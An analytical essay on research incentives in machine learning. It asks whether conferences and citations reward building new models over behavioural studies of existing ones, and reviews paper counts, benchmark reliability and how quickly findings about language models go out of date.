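Suppose a doctoral student is choosing between two projects. A new training method would take six months and have a 30 percent chance of acceptance, with 30 citations if accepted. A study of why a well-known model gives different answers to reworded questions would take eight months, because the student first has to find a pattern. The study would have a 24 percent chance of acceptance, but would get 40 citations if accepted because many people use the model. These numbers are invented, and rejected papers count for nothing. The student could also do the behavioural study and spend another month on a small fix for the problem it uncovers, which would give reviewers the new technique they like.

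| Project | Months | Chance of acceptance | Accepted papers per year | Citations per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 6 | 30% | 0.60 | 18.0 |
| Behavioural study | 8 | 24% | 0.36 | 14.4 |
| Behavioural study with a fix | 9 | 36% | 0.48 | 19.2 |

The behavioural study comes last in both columns, although each accepted study would get a third more citations than the method paper. If reviewers accepted both equally often, the study would match the method paper at 18 citations a year, but the student would still publish fewer papers. With a 33 percent acceptance rate, the study would lead in citations, with 19.8 a year. Because the study takes longer, a student who needs accepted papers to get a job would want its acceptance rate to be above 40 percent before choosing it. Equal treatment by reviewers might therefore not be enough to make that student choose the study.

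If the student can submit each paper three times, and its chance of acceptance is the same and independent each time, the method paper has a 66 percent chance of eventual acceptance and the behavioural study 56 percent. Resubmission therefore cuts the method paper's lead in expected citations from 25 to 17 percent, ignoring revision time. But if the company replaces the model in the meantime, a study of the old one may interest fewer readers.

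### Nakkiran and Belkin's missing category

A student's chances of getting a paper accepted depend on its reviewers and the instructions they are given. Nakkiran and Belkin (2022), in *Incentivizing Empirical Science in Machine Learning*, a proposal for an ICLR workshop on evaluation standards, argued that the main conferences made no provision for experiments that neither prove a theorem nor improve an application. In their view, the conferences didn't distinguish science from technology, so they judged scientific work by the standards of technology.

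Nakkiran and Belkin listed five pieces of evidence. The latest NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR had no subject area for experiments aimed at understanding existing systems, so these papers went to scattered groups of reviewers. None of the three calls for papers mentioned such research. General machine learning conferences gave reviewers no guidelines for judging it, and reviewers often asked for better performance. Reviewers also asked for "theoretical justification" of experiments that were valuable on their own. Researchers kept organising workshops on the subject, which Nakkiran and Belkin took as a sign that the conferences weren't meeting a need.

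The points about subject areas and calls for papers are the strongest part of the case, and anyone could check them. They are partly out of date, though, because NeurIPS now explicitly encourages analysis of existing methods. Nakkiran and Belkin call the problem "folklore" in the community. They cite Sculley and colleagues for the claim that reviewers practically require a new best score, but Sculley and colleagues relied on their own experience. The workshops could equally be a sign that the subject was thriving.

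Mathematical theory was the exception. It seldom improved an application, yet it had its own subject areas and frequently won best-paper awards. Reviewers evidently could accept work without such improvements when they recognised it as a legitimate kind of research.

Nakkiran and Belkin trace the low status of experiments to an old dispute in computer science. In 1989 the computer scientist Tony Hoare wrote that experiment is sometimes the only way to find out what computers will do, but that such experiments "are not even science" because nobody can generalise from them. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, had taken the opposite view in their 1975 Turing Award lecture. They called each new program an experiment whose behaviour offers clues to an answer, and thought that people could study computers as botanists study plants. Their view only partly favours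 the critics, because if every new program is an experiment, people who build models are doing science too, at least when they look carefully at what they have built.

Nakkiran and Belkin argue, against Hoare, that theorems alone are not enough. Trained networks are too complicated for existing mathematics, and often nobody can state the theorem to be proved. To prove that a dog classifier works on ordinary photographs, a mathematician would need a formal definition of an ordinary photograph, whereas an experimenter can collect several varied sets of photographs and test the classifier on those. They point out that biologists study life without an exact definition of it.

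Under the proposal, conferences would create a subject area called "Experimental Science of Machine Learning", name it in the call for papers and give a best-paper award for it. A more ambitious version was an endowed annual prize open to all papers from the previous year. The area would welcome surprising experiments, with or without an explanation, and general conjectures that tie several experiments together, as Kepler's laws did for observations of the planets. It would also take papers that extend, narrow or refute an earlier finding, careful tests of widely held beliefs, and new tools for measurement. Papers that are mainly theoretical or driven by applications would go elsewhere. The area is broader than the study of trained models because it includes experiments on how training works.

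Nakkiran and Belkin suggest that reviewers count a result as surprising if a reasonable fraction of experts, closer to 20 percent than 99, would have predicted it wrongly. They also suggest imagining that the experiment had come out the other way. If most experts would have believed either result, the paper is worth accepting because it settles the question. Reviewers who want more experiments should say which claim lacks support and which experiment would supply it.

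They add that publishing an unsurprising experiment does little harm, while suppressing a surprising one does a lot. That argument is harder to defend at a conference with over 20,000 submissions, where every paper accepted leniently takes up some of readers' attention.

In the student's example, the subject area would matter more than the award. Suppose 500 accepted papers compete for one prize, and winning brings 1,000 citations. The prize adds two expected citations to each paper, and the behavioural study still has a lower expected return than the new method, at 15.1 citations a year compared with 18. Sympathetic reviewers in the subject area would reverse the order if they raised the study's chance of acceptance from 24 to 33 percent. An award could still help indirectly, by persuading reviewers that the work is respectable.

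### Predictions and other motives

If rewards influence researchers as much as critics suppose, we would expect many of them to attach their behavioural findings to a new method, as the student in the example is tempted to do. Diaz-Rodriguez makes a similar complaint, that testing an idea puts researchers at a disadvantage unless they bundle it with large experiments or an elaborate system. But researchers who find a fault naturally try to repair it, so papers that combine a finding with a new method are only weak evidence that rewards shape their work. The evidence would be stronger if such repairs were less common in workshops and journals whose reviewers don't expect them.

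Behavioural studies without a new method should also make up a larger share of the work outside the main conferences, in workshops, specialist journals, blog posts and company reports. Weak papers end up in some of the same places, so a fair test would have to compare papers of similar quality or follow what happens to rejected papers.

The main objection is that researchers also choose questions because they are curious about them, know how to answer them and can afford to. *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* lists scientists' own interests and outside demand for results alongside priority and reputation, and gives prizes and salary a smaller role. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), which analysed papers in biomedicine and chemistry, found that scientists avoid most risky projects but still take on more than they would if they only wanted to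 maximise citations. Lack of skill could explain some of the shortage of behavioural studies, whatever reviewers prefer, since Rahwan and colleagues observed that the people who build AI systems rarely have training in behavioural experiments. Cost often favours behavioural studies, because sending questions to an existing model is usually much cheaper than training a new one. If money alone decided what people studied, poorer universities would have many behavioural researchers.

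All of this is consistent with the multitask model, which already includes curiosity as a motive. Even after the benchmark reward rises by half, the researcher in the first table still spends two days a month on understanding. Other motives limit how much a change in rewards can achieve, and a count of papers at one moment can't separate their effect from that of rewards.

A change in the rules would be a better test. If one conference starts to welcome behavioural studies and similar conferences don't, submissions of such studies should rise more there than elsewhere. Curiosity, skill and cost are unlikely to change at that conference alone on the same date. The comparison is essential because language models have made behaviour more interesting to everybody. The speed of the response would also help to distinguish the two explanations. Researchers who respond to rewards could change their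 plans within one or two submission deadlines, whereas selection would take as long as students need to finish their doctorates and start their own laboratories.

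## Counts of papers that build models and papers that study them

If rewards steer researchers away from behavioural studies, a count of published papers should show some sign of it. But critics who complain of a shortage may mean that few such studies exist, that their number grows more slowly than the number of models, or that researchers do fewer than would be worthwhile. Counting papers can show whether few exist, if people agree on what to count. Comparing growth rates also requires counting models, and deciding whether there are too few studies requires estimating what another one would be worth.

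### A search for words in abstracts

In *Closing the AI Knowledge Gap* (2018), Epstein, Payne and colleagues searched the abstracts of all 7,241 papers presented at NeurIPS from 1987 to 2017. If an abstract contained "new", "novel", "we propose" or "we introduce", they counted the paper as introducing a model. If it contained "we study", "we examine", "we compare" or "we analyze", and none of the first four terms, they counted it as a study of earlier models. They excluded papers with none of the eight terms.

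The nine researchers, who included Rahwan and Cebrian, plotted a running total for each group and concluded that the study of existing systems "severely" lags behind the production of new ones. They gave no totals in the text and described the graph as "proxy evidence". Rahwan and Cebrian's essay for Nautilus has a similar graph, with the divergence described as "hypothesized" in the caption.

On a graph of running totals, the gap between papers that build models and papers that study them can widen even while the number of studies is growing proportionally faster. Suppose that in three successive years researchers publish 100, 200 and 400 papers that build models, and 5, 20 and 80 that study them. The number of studies quadruples each year while the number of other papers only doubles, yet the gap between the running totals grows from 95 papers to 595.

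The word search also misclassifies papers. Epstein and colleagues' abstract proposes a marketplace where outsiders could test other people's algorithms, but it contains "new" and "we propose", so their rule counts it as a paper that builds a model. The rule does the same with a behavioural study that introduces a new test. It can also count theory papers as studies of models, because "we analyze" often announces a mathematical proof. Theory was a substantial part of the field at the time. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) puts theoretical papers at 24 percent of those at IJCAI, a general AI conference, in 2015, falling to 9 percent by 2024.

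An invented sample of 1,000 papers shows how much these errors can matter.

| What the paper does | Counted as building | Counted as studying | Not counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presents a new method | 600 | 20 | 80 | 700 |
| Studies how trained models behave | 110 | 60 | 30 | 200 |
| Proves theorems | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| All papers | 760 | 110 | 130 | 1,000 |

There are 3.5 method papers for every behavioural study, but the word search gives a ratio of 6.9 to 1. If researchers started naming every test and announcing it with "we introduce", so that 150 of the behavioural studies contained a building term and the search counted only 20 as studies, its ratio would rise to 11.4 to 1 with no change in what anyone works on. Errors can also lower the ratio. If 130 of the method papers in the original table had contained "we compare our algorithm with others" instead of a building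 term, the search would have given 2.6 to 1.

The search is more likely to exaggerate the imbalance than to hide it, because "new" is such a common word. Still, 325 of the 760 papers in the table's "building" column would have to belong in the "studying" column for the two to be equal. If the real gap was close to that wide, papers that built models outnumbered papers that studied them at NeurIPS before 2018. The search is much weaker evidence of how the proportions changed.

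### Reading the papers instead

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues went sentence by sentence through the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions of the 100 most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, noting every quality that the authors presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96 percent of the papers, building on past work in 88 percent, efficiency in 84 percent and novelty in 77 percent. The novelty was mostly in a method or a theoretical result. Authors rarely criticised earlier papers explicitly, and very few recommended their own paper for applying an existing method to a new subject.

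Two members of the team independently read 40 of the papers. They agreed on 87 percent of their decisions about sentences, but only moderately on which values a whole paper expressed. The team also tried automatic labelling, including keyword searches, which picked up the obvious values but missed the subtler ones. This is another reason to be wary of Epstein's count.

These percentages are better evidence than anything Lipton and Steinhardt had for their belief that the field prizes technical novelty. But they don't show how many papers are behavioural studies, because a paper about how classifiers fail will also mention performance. The sample also consists of highly cited papers, and researchers cite a method when they use it, so method papers would probably dominate even if reviewers had no preference. Finding out whether novelty helps a paper get accepted would require reading the rejected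 papers as well.

*The Nature of NLP* (Pramanick, Hou and colleagues, 2024) counts new methods and new findings separately in research on human language, known as natural language processing or NLP. The team read 1,995 abstracts published between 1974 and early 2024 in the conferences and journals of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and marked 5,890 statements that described a contribution. New methods made up 27.2 percent of the contributions, about twice the 12.6 percent that were new knowledge about methods or models.

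All types of knowledge together came to 67 percent, but more than half of that was knowledge about tasks, a category that includes statements that one technique outperforms an earlier one. The total is therefore weak evidence that language researchers mainly study things. Pramanick and colleagues also found that individual papers now make more kinds of contribution than ever before. Because the word search counts any paper that both introduces and studies something as building, it would probably miss more studies in recent years than in early ones.

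*The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025) applies the same categories to research on African languages and reports 27 percent for knowledge about methods and 26 percent for new methods. The similar shares are misleading because the paper's knowledge category includes developing and adopting methods as well as evaluating them.

### How other researchers use analysis

Two leading natural language processing conferences, ACL's annual meeting and EMNLP, have had a separate category for interpretability and analysis since 2020. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, counted 90 papers in the category in 2020 and 160 in 2023, a 78 percent increase and the largest for any category that had existed since 2020. The category is broader than behavioural research because it includes work on models' inner workings.

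Mosbach and colleagues then built a citation network of 185,384 papers. A few famous papers can dominate an average, so they calculated the chance that a random analysis paper has more citations than a random paper from another category in the same year. The chance was 57.1 percent against machine translation papers from 2023, and only papers on ethics and on large language models did better than analysis papers that year. Most citations of analysis papers came from outside the subfield, although the team used software to guess the category of most citing papers.

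High citation counts for analysis papers could mean that the field values analysis, or that its reviewers reject too much of it. If reviewers hold analysis papers to a higher standard, the ones they accept will be better than average and should attract more citations. We can tell these explanations apart by comparing papers that were barely accepted. If the analysis papers among them get more citations than the method papers, reviewers are probably too hard on analysis.

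The team also surveyed 138 people in language research, 61 percent of whom didn't work on analysis. Of that group, 60 percent said analysis papers had given them research ideas. Most respondents thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower but still possible without such work. People who think analysis is a waste of time were probably less likely to fill in the questionnaire, but those who worked in the subfield rated its effect on progress lower than the others did.

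Mosbach and colleagues looked separately at the 50 most cited papers outside the subfield, which mostly present widely used datasets, models and methods. Analysis papers had strongly influenced 22 of them, according to automatic labels from the search service Semantic Scholar. Analysis had more effect on less famous work. Over a third of the papers outside the subfield that drew heavily on the ten most cited analysis papers proposed new methods, such as ways to reduce social bias.

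Research on interpretability and explanation includes fewer behavioural studies than the size of the subfield suggests. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) examines papers on these topics from the three main machine learning conferences, along with 79 of the 2,871 papers accepted at CVPR, a computer vision conference, and 108 of the 1,978 accepted at ACL. At every venue, most of these papers propose new methods for understanding models.

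### What safety papers cover

Research on AI safety should contain many behavioural studies, because safety researchers want to know when a model will do harm. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI or one of six American universities. Strauss and colleagues used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight topics. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment, which means training models to behave as intended, and on testing and evaluation.

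The team also searched the whole collection for words connected with risky uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers contained any of these words. After dividing joint papers among their authors' institutions, the team found 6 company papers and 16 university papers on a group of behavioural problems that included flattery and persuasion. None dealt with users who become addicted to a chatbot or form a relationship with it.

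These figures suggest that few researchers study how models behave with ordinary users. They don't show that companies neglect behaviour, because testing a model before its release can be a behavioural study. The 4 and 6 percent are probably too low, because a keyword search misses papers that describe the same problem in other words. The team also didn't collect papers directly from Meta's website.

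### Growth since 2022

The NeurIPS count ends in 2017, before researchers in many fields began examining the same few large language models. In *LLLMs*, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for research on these models' limitations, such as faulty reasoning and invented facts. They began with 245,835 papers from January 2022 to March 2025. Most came from a preprint server, where researchers post papers before review, and the rest came from ICLR and leading language venues. A keyword filter reduced these to 64,110. A language model then rated each abstract from 0, for no mention of language models, to 5. Its ratings matched people's about as well as people's ratings matched each other.

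| Rating | How the abstract treats limitations | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doesn't mention them | 12,430 |
| 2 | Mentions one briefly, for example to justify a new method | 24,721 |
| 3 | Discusses one or two, but not as the main subject | 7,331 |
| 4 | Makes them a major focus | 6,758 |
| 5 | Is entirely about them | 559 |

Kostikova and colleagues count every paper rated 3 or higher as research on limitations, which gives 14,648 papers. Research on limitations rose to more than 30 percent of all papers on language models by early 2025, so it was growing faster than language model research as a whole. Counting only papers rated 4 or 5 gives 7,317, or about one in seven of those that mention language models. The software tended to rate abstracts too high.

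Some of these papers also present new methods. One abstract that Kostikova and colleagues use as an example introduces a "novel and efficient" technique for getting past a model's safeguards and reports that it succeeded in 92 percent of attempts. The success rate is a finding about how models behave, but Epstein and colleagues' count would put the paper on the building side because its abstract uses the word "novel". The papers rated 2, the largest group in the table, fit the critics' account that researchers mention a weakness mainly to introduce a remedy, but they also fit the ordinary habit of opening a paper with a problem.

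Research on benchmarks has grown even faster. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) identifies 160 papers on benchmarks for large language models in 2022, 861 in 2023, 2,735 in 2024 and 5,277 in 2025. That is a 33-fold increase in three years, while submissions to the main conferences grew far less. But a benchmark paper may only rank models, without finding any regularity in what they do.

*Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of findings about models drawn from ICLR papers, extracted no clear finding from about 45 percent of the ICLR 2025 papers it covers. Most of the findings it did extract are each based on one model and one dataset.

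The picture from before 2018 is therefore out of date for language research, where researchers now publish thousands of papers a year that test models or discuss their failures. It may still be accurate in other fields. In the preprint server's categories for computer vision and for machine learning in general, fewer than 20 percent of papers were about large language models, so these counts leave out most of the work in both fields. Nobody has repeated the NeurIPS count by reading the papers carefully instead of searching for keywords, so it's hard to say how much the conference has changed.

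### Studies that appear after the next model

Additional studies are less useful if they describe models that people have stopped using. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) collected 1,845 publications that compared large language models with each other, with people or with some other standard. For each publication, Gabashvili determined how old the newest model tested was when the paper appeared online, and whether the model's developer had already released a successor.

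| Year of publication | Publications | Median age of newest model (days) | Appeared after a successor's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 190 | 246 | 68.9% |
| 2024 | 497 | 482 | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 426 | 557 | 91.9% |
| 2026 (to November 28) | 732 | 531 | 97.0% |

Some of the rise in age after 2023 was unavoidable, because large language models were so new that the newest model was at least a year old in only 16 percent of the 2023 publications. The sample is also heavily medical, and 88 percent of it is journal articles, which take longer to appear than preprints. The median model was 218 days old when a preprint appeared and about 505 days old when a journal article did. Among journal articles with usable dates that appeared after a successor to their model, 81 percent reached the journal when the successor was already out, so faster reviewing would solve only a small part of the problem.

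A finding about a model remains true of that model after a newer one replaces it. If a 2024 model gives worse medical advice when a question contains spelling mistakes, that is a good reason to test the 2026 model for the same fault. But until somebody runs that test, nobody knows whether the finding still applies to the model people are using.

These delays support a somewhat different version of Epstein and colleagues' claim that studies can't keep up with models. They compared numbers of papers, but most models announced in a paper are probably never run by anyone except their authors. Studies will always lag behind if every such model counts equally, but that lag hardly matters. When models are weighted by how many people use them, a few commercial systems make up most of the total, and researchers study those heavily. Researchers mainly lack time to study these systems, because developers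 replace them before much of the research appears.

### Fewer than would be worthwhile

None of these counts can show that there are too few behavioural studies, just as a ratio of one fire inspector to every hundred builders can't show that a town has too few inspectors. Whether the town needs more depends on how many fires another inspector would prevent.

One of Mosbach's respondents raised a similar problem with the survey. The questions asked whether analysis was useful, and the respondent pointed out that useful work may still not be the best use of limited time and money. Of the 138 people surveyed, 133 considered analysis important, but we can't tell from this whether they would give up any new models to get more of it.

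*Trained models as scientific specimens* (2026) argues that there are too few studies of trained models because developers have put models into use on a scale that "has outpaced our ability to understand them". That scale is a reason to expect more studies to be valuable, since a fault in a widely used model affects many people. It doesn't show how many faults another hundred studies would find, or how many of those the developers would have found anyway.

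Citations measure a paper's value to other researchers, so they give only a partial comparison of the two kinds of work. *Internal and External Impacts of Natural Language Processing Papers* (Zhang, 2025) compared academic citations with mentions in patents, news media and policy documents for papers presented at three leading language conferences from 1979 to 2024. The two were usually correlated, but papers on ethics, bias and fairness received considerable attention in policy documents and far fewer academic citations. Many studies of how models treat different groups of people belong to that topic, so a hiring committee that counts citations will tend to undervalue them. Estimating by how much would require knowing what officials did differently after reading them.

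## Arguments for rewarding new models over the study of old ones

A shortage of behavioural studies may be acceptable if models improve faster because the field gives most of its prestige to the people who build them. Defenders of the present rewards can point to what competition over benchmarks has achieved. They can also argue that knowledge about a particular model loses its value as soon as a better one replaces it.

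### Rankings that hold up on new data

Hardt thinks machine learning benchmarks stayed useful because models usually rank in the same order on different datasets, even though their scores change. Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because researchers put their test data online, and statisticians would have expected the leaderboards to become meaningless as people fitted their models to the quirks of the tests.

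*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses the phrase "iron rule" for the norm that researchers must justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the state of the art. The phrase comes from Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). Sculley and colleagues criticized much the same norm in 2018, so the two sides mostly agree about what the field does.

The main evidence on rankings comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019). They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals and paid online workers to check the labels. They then tested a decade's worth of published models on 10,000 new ImageNet pictures and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 pictures.

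Accuracy on the new pictures fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10. By the contest measure that allows five guesses per picture, the best ImageNet model of 2018 got 90 percent of the new pictures right, compared with 89 percent of the old ones for the best model in the 2013 contest.

If researchers had fitted their models to the old test pictures, the later models should have gained less on the new ones, since their builders had had more chances to do it. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. On ImageNet, accuracy in percent followed

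new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

so each point gained on the old pictures was worth slightly more than a point on the new ones. On CIFAR-10 it was worth about 1.7 points.

They also sketched a simple model in which such a pattern would arise. Each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the pictures follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. Accuracy is then

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

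where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given value. If the new pictures are harder on average but just as varied, the number inside Φ drops by the same amount for every classifier, and their order stays the same. A drop of 0.33 fits the published figures well, as the last column shows.

| Model | Old pictures | New pictures | Change in rank | Predicted for new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
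| Fisher vectors (an approach older than AlexNet) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65th to 65th | 24% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64th to 64th | 43% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21st to 21st | 67% |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4th to 1st | 73% |
| PNASNet Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1st to 3rd | 73% |

Recht and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration. The order did change among the top networks, where consecutive scores differed by a few tenths of a point. A large lead on ImageNet was therefore trustworthy, unlike one of 0.4 points.

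Much of the drop came from how the team had chosen its pictures. At least ten workers had judged whether each photograph matched its label, and the team picked new photographs that got about the same share of yes votes as the old ones. But most candidates from Flickr matched their labels less well than the pictures ImageNet's makers had already selected, so a high vote for a new photograph was more often due to luck, another case of the winner's curse. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed every picture to 40 workers. On average, 85.2 percent of them accepted an old picture and 80.7 percent a new one. After the correction for luck, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. This supports the defenders of benchmarks, because it makes the models look less fragile and doesn't change their rankings.

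Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why ten years of competition didn't spoil the test sets. Blum and Hardt's Ladder, a procedure for contests, reports a new score only when an entry clearly beats the best so far, so competitors learn little about the test's quirks. Researchers who ignore everything except clear improvements may be doing much the same without intending to. If so, the preoccupation with wins has had a benefit that its critics overlooked. Alternatively, the networks people can train may be too alike for anyone to exploit the quirks. The experiment gives little reason to prefer either explanation. It also can't rule out that reusing the test set inflated every model's score by the same amount.

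For a harder test, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, assembled a dataset as large as ImageNet but drastically different from it, and trained the main architectures of the ImageNet years on it from scratch. The architectures ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

These stable rankings are compatible with Melis and colleagues' finding that proper tuning could move the LSTM from last place to first. Recht and colleagues tested the models as their builders had left them, so a badly tuned baseline would still be at a disadvantage on new photographs. Their result shows that the winning model was better, but not that it won for the reason given in its paper. The evidence for stable rankings also comes entirely from classifying pictures, mostly from the internet, so the same architectures might rank differently on, say, microscope slides.

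Recht's study, which tested existing models and introduced no new method, provides some of the best evidence that competition over new models works.

### Donoho on data, code and contests

Donoho (2023), a statistician at Stanford, argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* that deep learning gets too much of the credit for recent progress. Donoho credits three habits: researchers share their data, share code that anyone can rerun at once, and set contests with a fixed task, a score and a public leaderboard. Someone who hears of a rival's result can repeat the experiment within minutes, change something and post a better score. Donoho thinks that if another technique had won the ImageNet contest in 2012, the money and talent might have followed it and produced similar advances. This can't be tested, but Donoho points out that contests had already improved face, fingerprint and speech recognition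 for decades with older methods.

Donoho considers what happens when shared data, shared code or a contest is missing. The Netflix Prize supplied data and a leaderboard, but the teams couldn't build on each other's work because they didn't widely share code. Medical researchers often publish methods and results but must keep patients' records private. When researchers share data and code without a contest, as they usually do in behavioural studies, others can check the work, but there is no single number that many people will compete to improve.

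Donoho also acknowledges what contests displaced. In earlier decades, a data analysis "challenge" might ask entrants to understand a dataset or find an interesting way to look at it. In the mid-1980s, organisers in language processing and biometrics began to rank entries automatically by a score fixed in advance, which Donoho calls radical in its clarity but also in its "narrowness of focus". Donoho also says that the winner of a close contest may be a set of random tweaks that happened to score well, and that competitions "don't, inevitably, produce lasting results or knowledge". Other researchers are supposed to remedy this by examining the winning entries critically, but they need time and some reward for doing so. Even this account of competition therefore leaves a good deal of work for people who study existing models.

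Research that doesn't build models can use these habits too. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) urges cognitive scientists to adopt them, and cites a large replication analysis in which 38 percent of the code was unusable and only 31 percent of the workflows reproduced the published results. Some of Donoho's examples reward contestants for finding things out. In one, the organisers created artificial clinical trial data, hid distinct groups in it, and offered $30,000 to the team that best recovered them.

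A contest in behavioural research could use the same design. The organisers would release a trained model, and competitors would submit rules predicting how it responds to prompts nobody has tried yet. Whoever found the most useful regularities would win. Finding such regularities is close to what Holtzman and colleagues mean by explaining a model's behaviour. Donoho makes a good case for giving researchers a shared target, but the target doesn't have to be a better model.

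### Why language models strain the system

Hardt thinks benchmark scores have become a less reliable way to compare models. Everyone who competed on ImageNet trained on the same pictures. Large language models train on huge collections of internet text, and outsiders don't know how much of it resembles the test. A weaker model may score higher because more of its training text resembled the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same training for the task before scoring it.

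*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that GSM8K and MathQA, which both test mathematical problem-solving, rank the same language models in noticeably different orders. The two rankings agreed much better after each model had practised with a technique that needs no extra training data. Pairs of tests that already agreed still did after practice. A win on a language benchmark may therefore partly reflect preparation, and a reader can't tell how much from the score. The results also support having every model practise before testing to reduce this effect.

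Benchmark designers now also combine many tasks into one ranking. This is like combining many people's votes, and no method of doing that is perfect. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average position on three tasks, and model A leads because it beats model B on two of them. If two weaker models then enter and both beat A on the third task, A's average position gets worse and B can take the lead, even though neither A nor B has changed.

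| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before the new entries | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| B, before the new entries | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| A, after the new entries | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B, after the new entries | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging the scores themselves would avoid this problem, but tasks with widely varying scores would then count for more than the others. Hardt reports that adding weak models can reorder the leaders on popular benchmarks, and that rankings are more sensitive to such irrelevant changes when the tasks are more varied.

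Hardt worries most that people may become unable to grade models' answers. Researchers hope to use language models as judges, but these models favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct this bias with a sample of human judgments. But when the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the sample would, so 500 human judgments would be equivalent to at most 1,000.

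Making a benchmark harder as models improve does not guarantee continued progress. A dynamic benchmark alternates between training models and collecting new examples that they get wrong. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's research group reports a proof that progress on such a benchmark can stall after a few rounds.

Language models have clearly kept improving despite all this. But the argument from ImageNet is weakest for language models, which are the field's busiest area. A clear lead on ImageNet was a good reason for a reviewer to accept a paper in 2015, but a similar lead on a language benchmark is a weaker reason in 2026.

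### Whether Sculley changed sides

Sculley complained in 2018 that researchers treated experiments as contests, so the 2025 paper by Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues in favour of AI competitions looks like a reversal. They argue that traditional benchmarking is inadequate for generative models, which should be tested on entirely new tasks. Their main concern is that test questions leak into training data. Competition organisers have spent years learning to prevent leaks, because some entrants cheat. Sculley and several coauthors worked at Kaggle, which runs such competitions, so they had an interest in the conclusion, though that doesn't make it wrong.

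The two papers agree on measurement. An organised competition has no neglected baselines, because every team tunes its own entry and a neutral party scores them all on hidden data. The demand for new tasks also resembles the earlier request to try models on data unlike their test set.

Other complaints from 2018 still apply. Computing power and luck also help decide who wins a competition. Above all, a league table lists wins, while the 2018 paper held that the goal of science was knowledge. Competitions are compatible with that goal if they are used to measure models and somebody then works out why the winner won, but they conflict with it if coming first becomes the main way for researchers to get jobs.

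### How quickly findings expire

Even if benchmarks are losing their value, studies of old models may be losing theirs faster. Gabashvili found that by the time most comparisons of language models are now published, the newest model tested already has a successor. The field may therefore have little reason to reward careful descriptions of models that people are about to stop using.

The value of studying an old model depends mostly on how often a finding about one model is also true of the next. Suppose each model is in use for six months and a finding has the same chance p of still being true after each replacement. Its expected useful life is 6/(1 − p) months if it is published on the day the model is released, and 6p/(1 − p) months if it is published when the first successor is released.

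| Chance of surviving each replacement | Useful life if published at release | Useful life if published one model late |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 months | 0 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 6 months |
| 80% | 30 months | 24 months |
| 90% | 60 months | 54 months |

When publication is slow, findings that never carry over to newer models are useless by the time anyone can read them, while findings that carry over nine times in ten lose only a tenth of their value on average. The strength of the objection to studying old models therefore depends on how often a behavioural study's findings carry over.

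Holtzman and colleagues use a thought experiment to work out which kind of knowledge lasts. In it, a company releases the Newformer, a language model with a completely new architecture. Independent laboratories confirm that it beats existing models on the vast majority of benchmarks, including new ones. The composition of its training data is public, but training cost so much that nobody, including the company, can afford to repeat it. Smaller versions don't behave in the same interesting ways.

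Most of the usual methods fail on the Newformer. Researchers cannot run an ablation study, because that requires retraining. Many tools for examining the insides of Transformers, the models researchers know, rely on attention, a mechanism that lets each word draw directly on earlier ones, and the Newformer has no attention. Benchmarks show only that it is better. Researchers can still give it inputs and look at the outputs, and they will have better questions if they already know how Transformers behave. For example, they could ask whether the Newformer repeats phrases more often than its training text does, whether it needs fewer examples to pick up a new task, and whether it tends to copy when a user wants a paraphrase.

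Many language models were LSTMs before Transformers replaced them, and researchers could display the "gates" that control what an LSTM keeps in memory. Transformers have no such gates, so those techniques could not be used on them. Holtzman and colleagues point out that the field moved on without a theory of what LSTM language models could and couldn't do. They conclude that descriptions of behaviour will carry over to new models better than explanations tied to one architecture.

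Categories such as "copying" might also go out of date. Holtzman and colleagues think this is very unlikely as long as developers train models to mimic things that people can understand, because people will then recognise patterns in the results. Their argument is convincing for broad categories but less so for precise claims, or for models that learn a task by trial and error and may find methods that no person uses.

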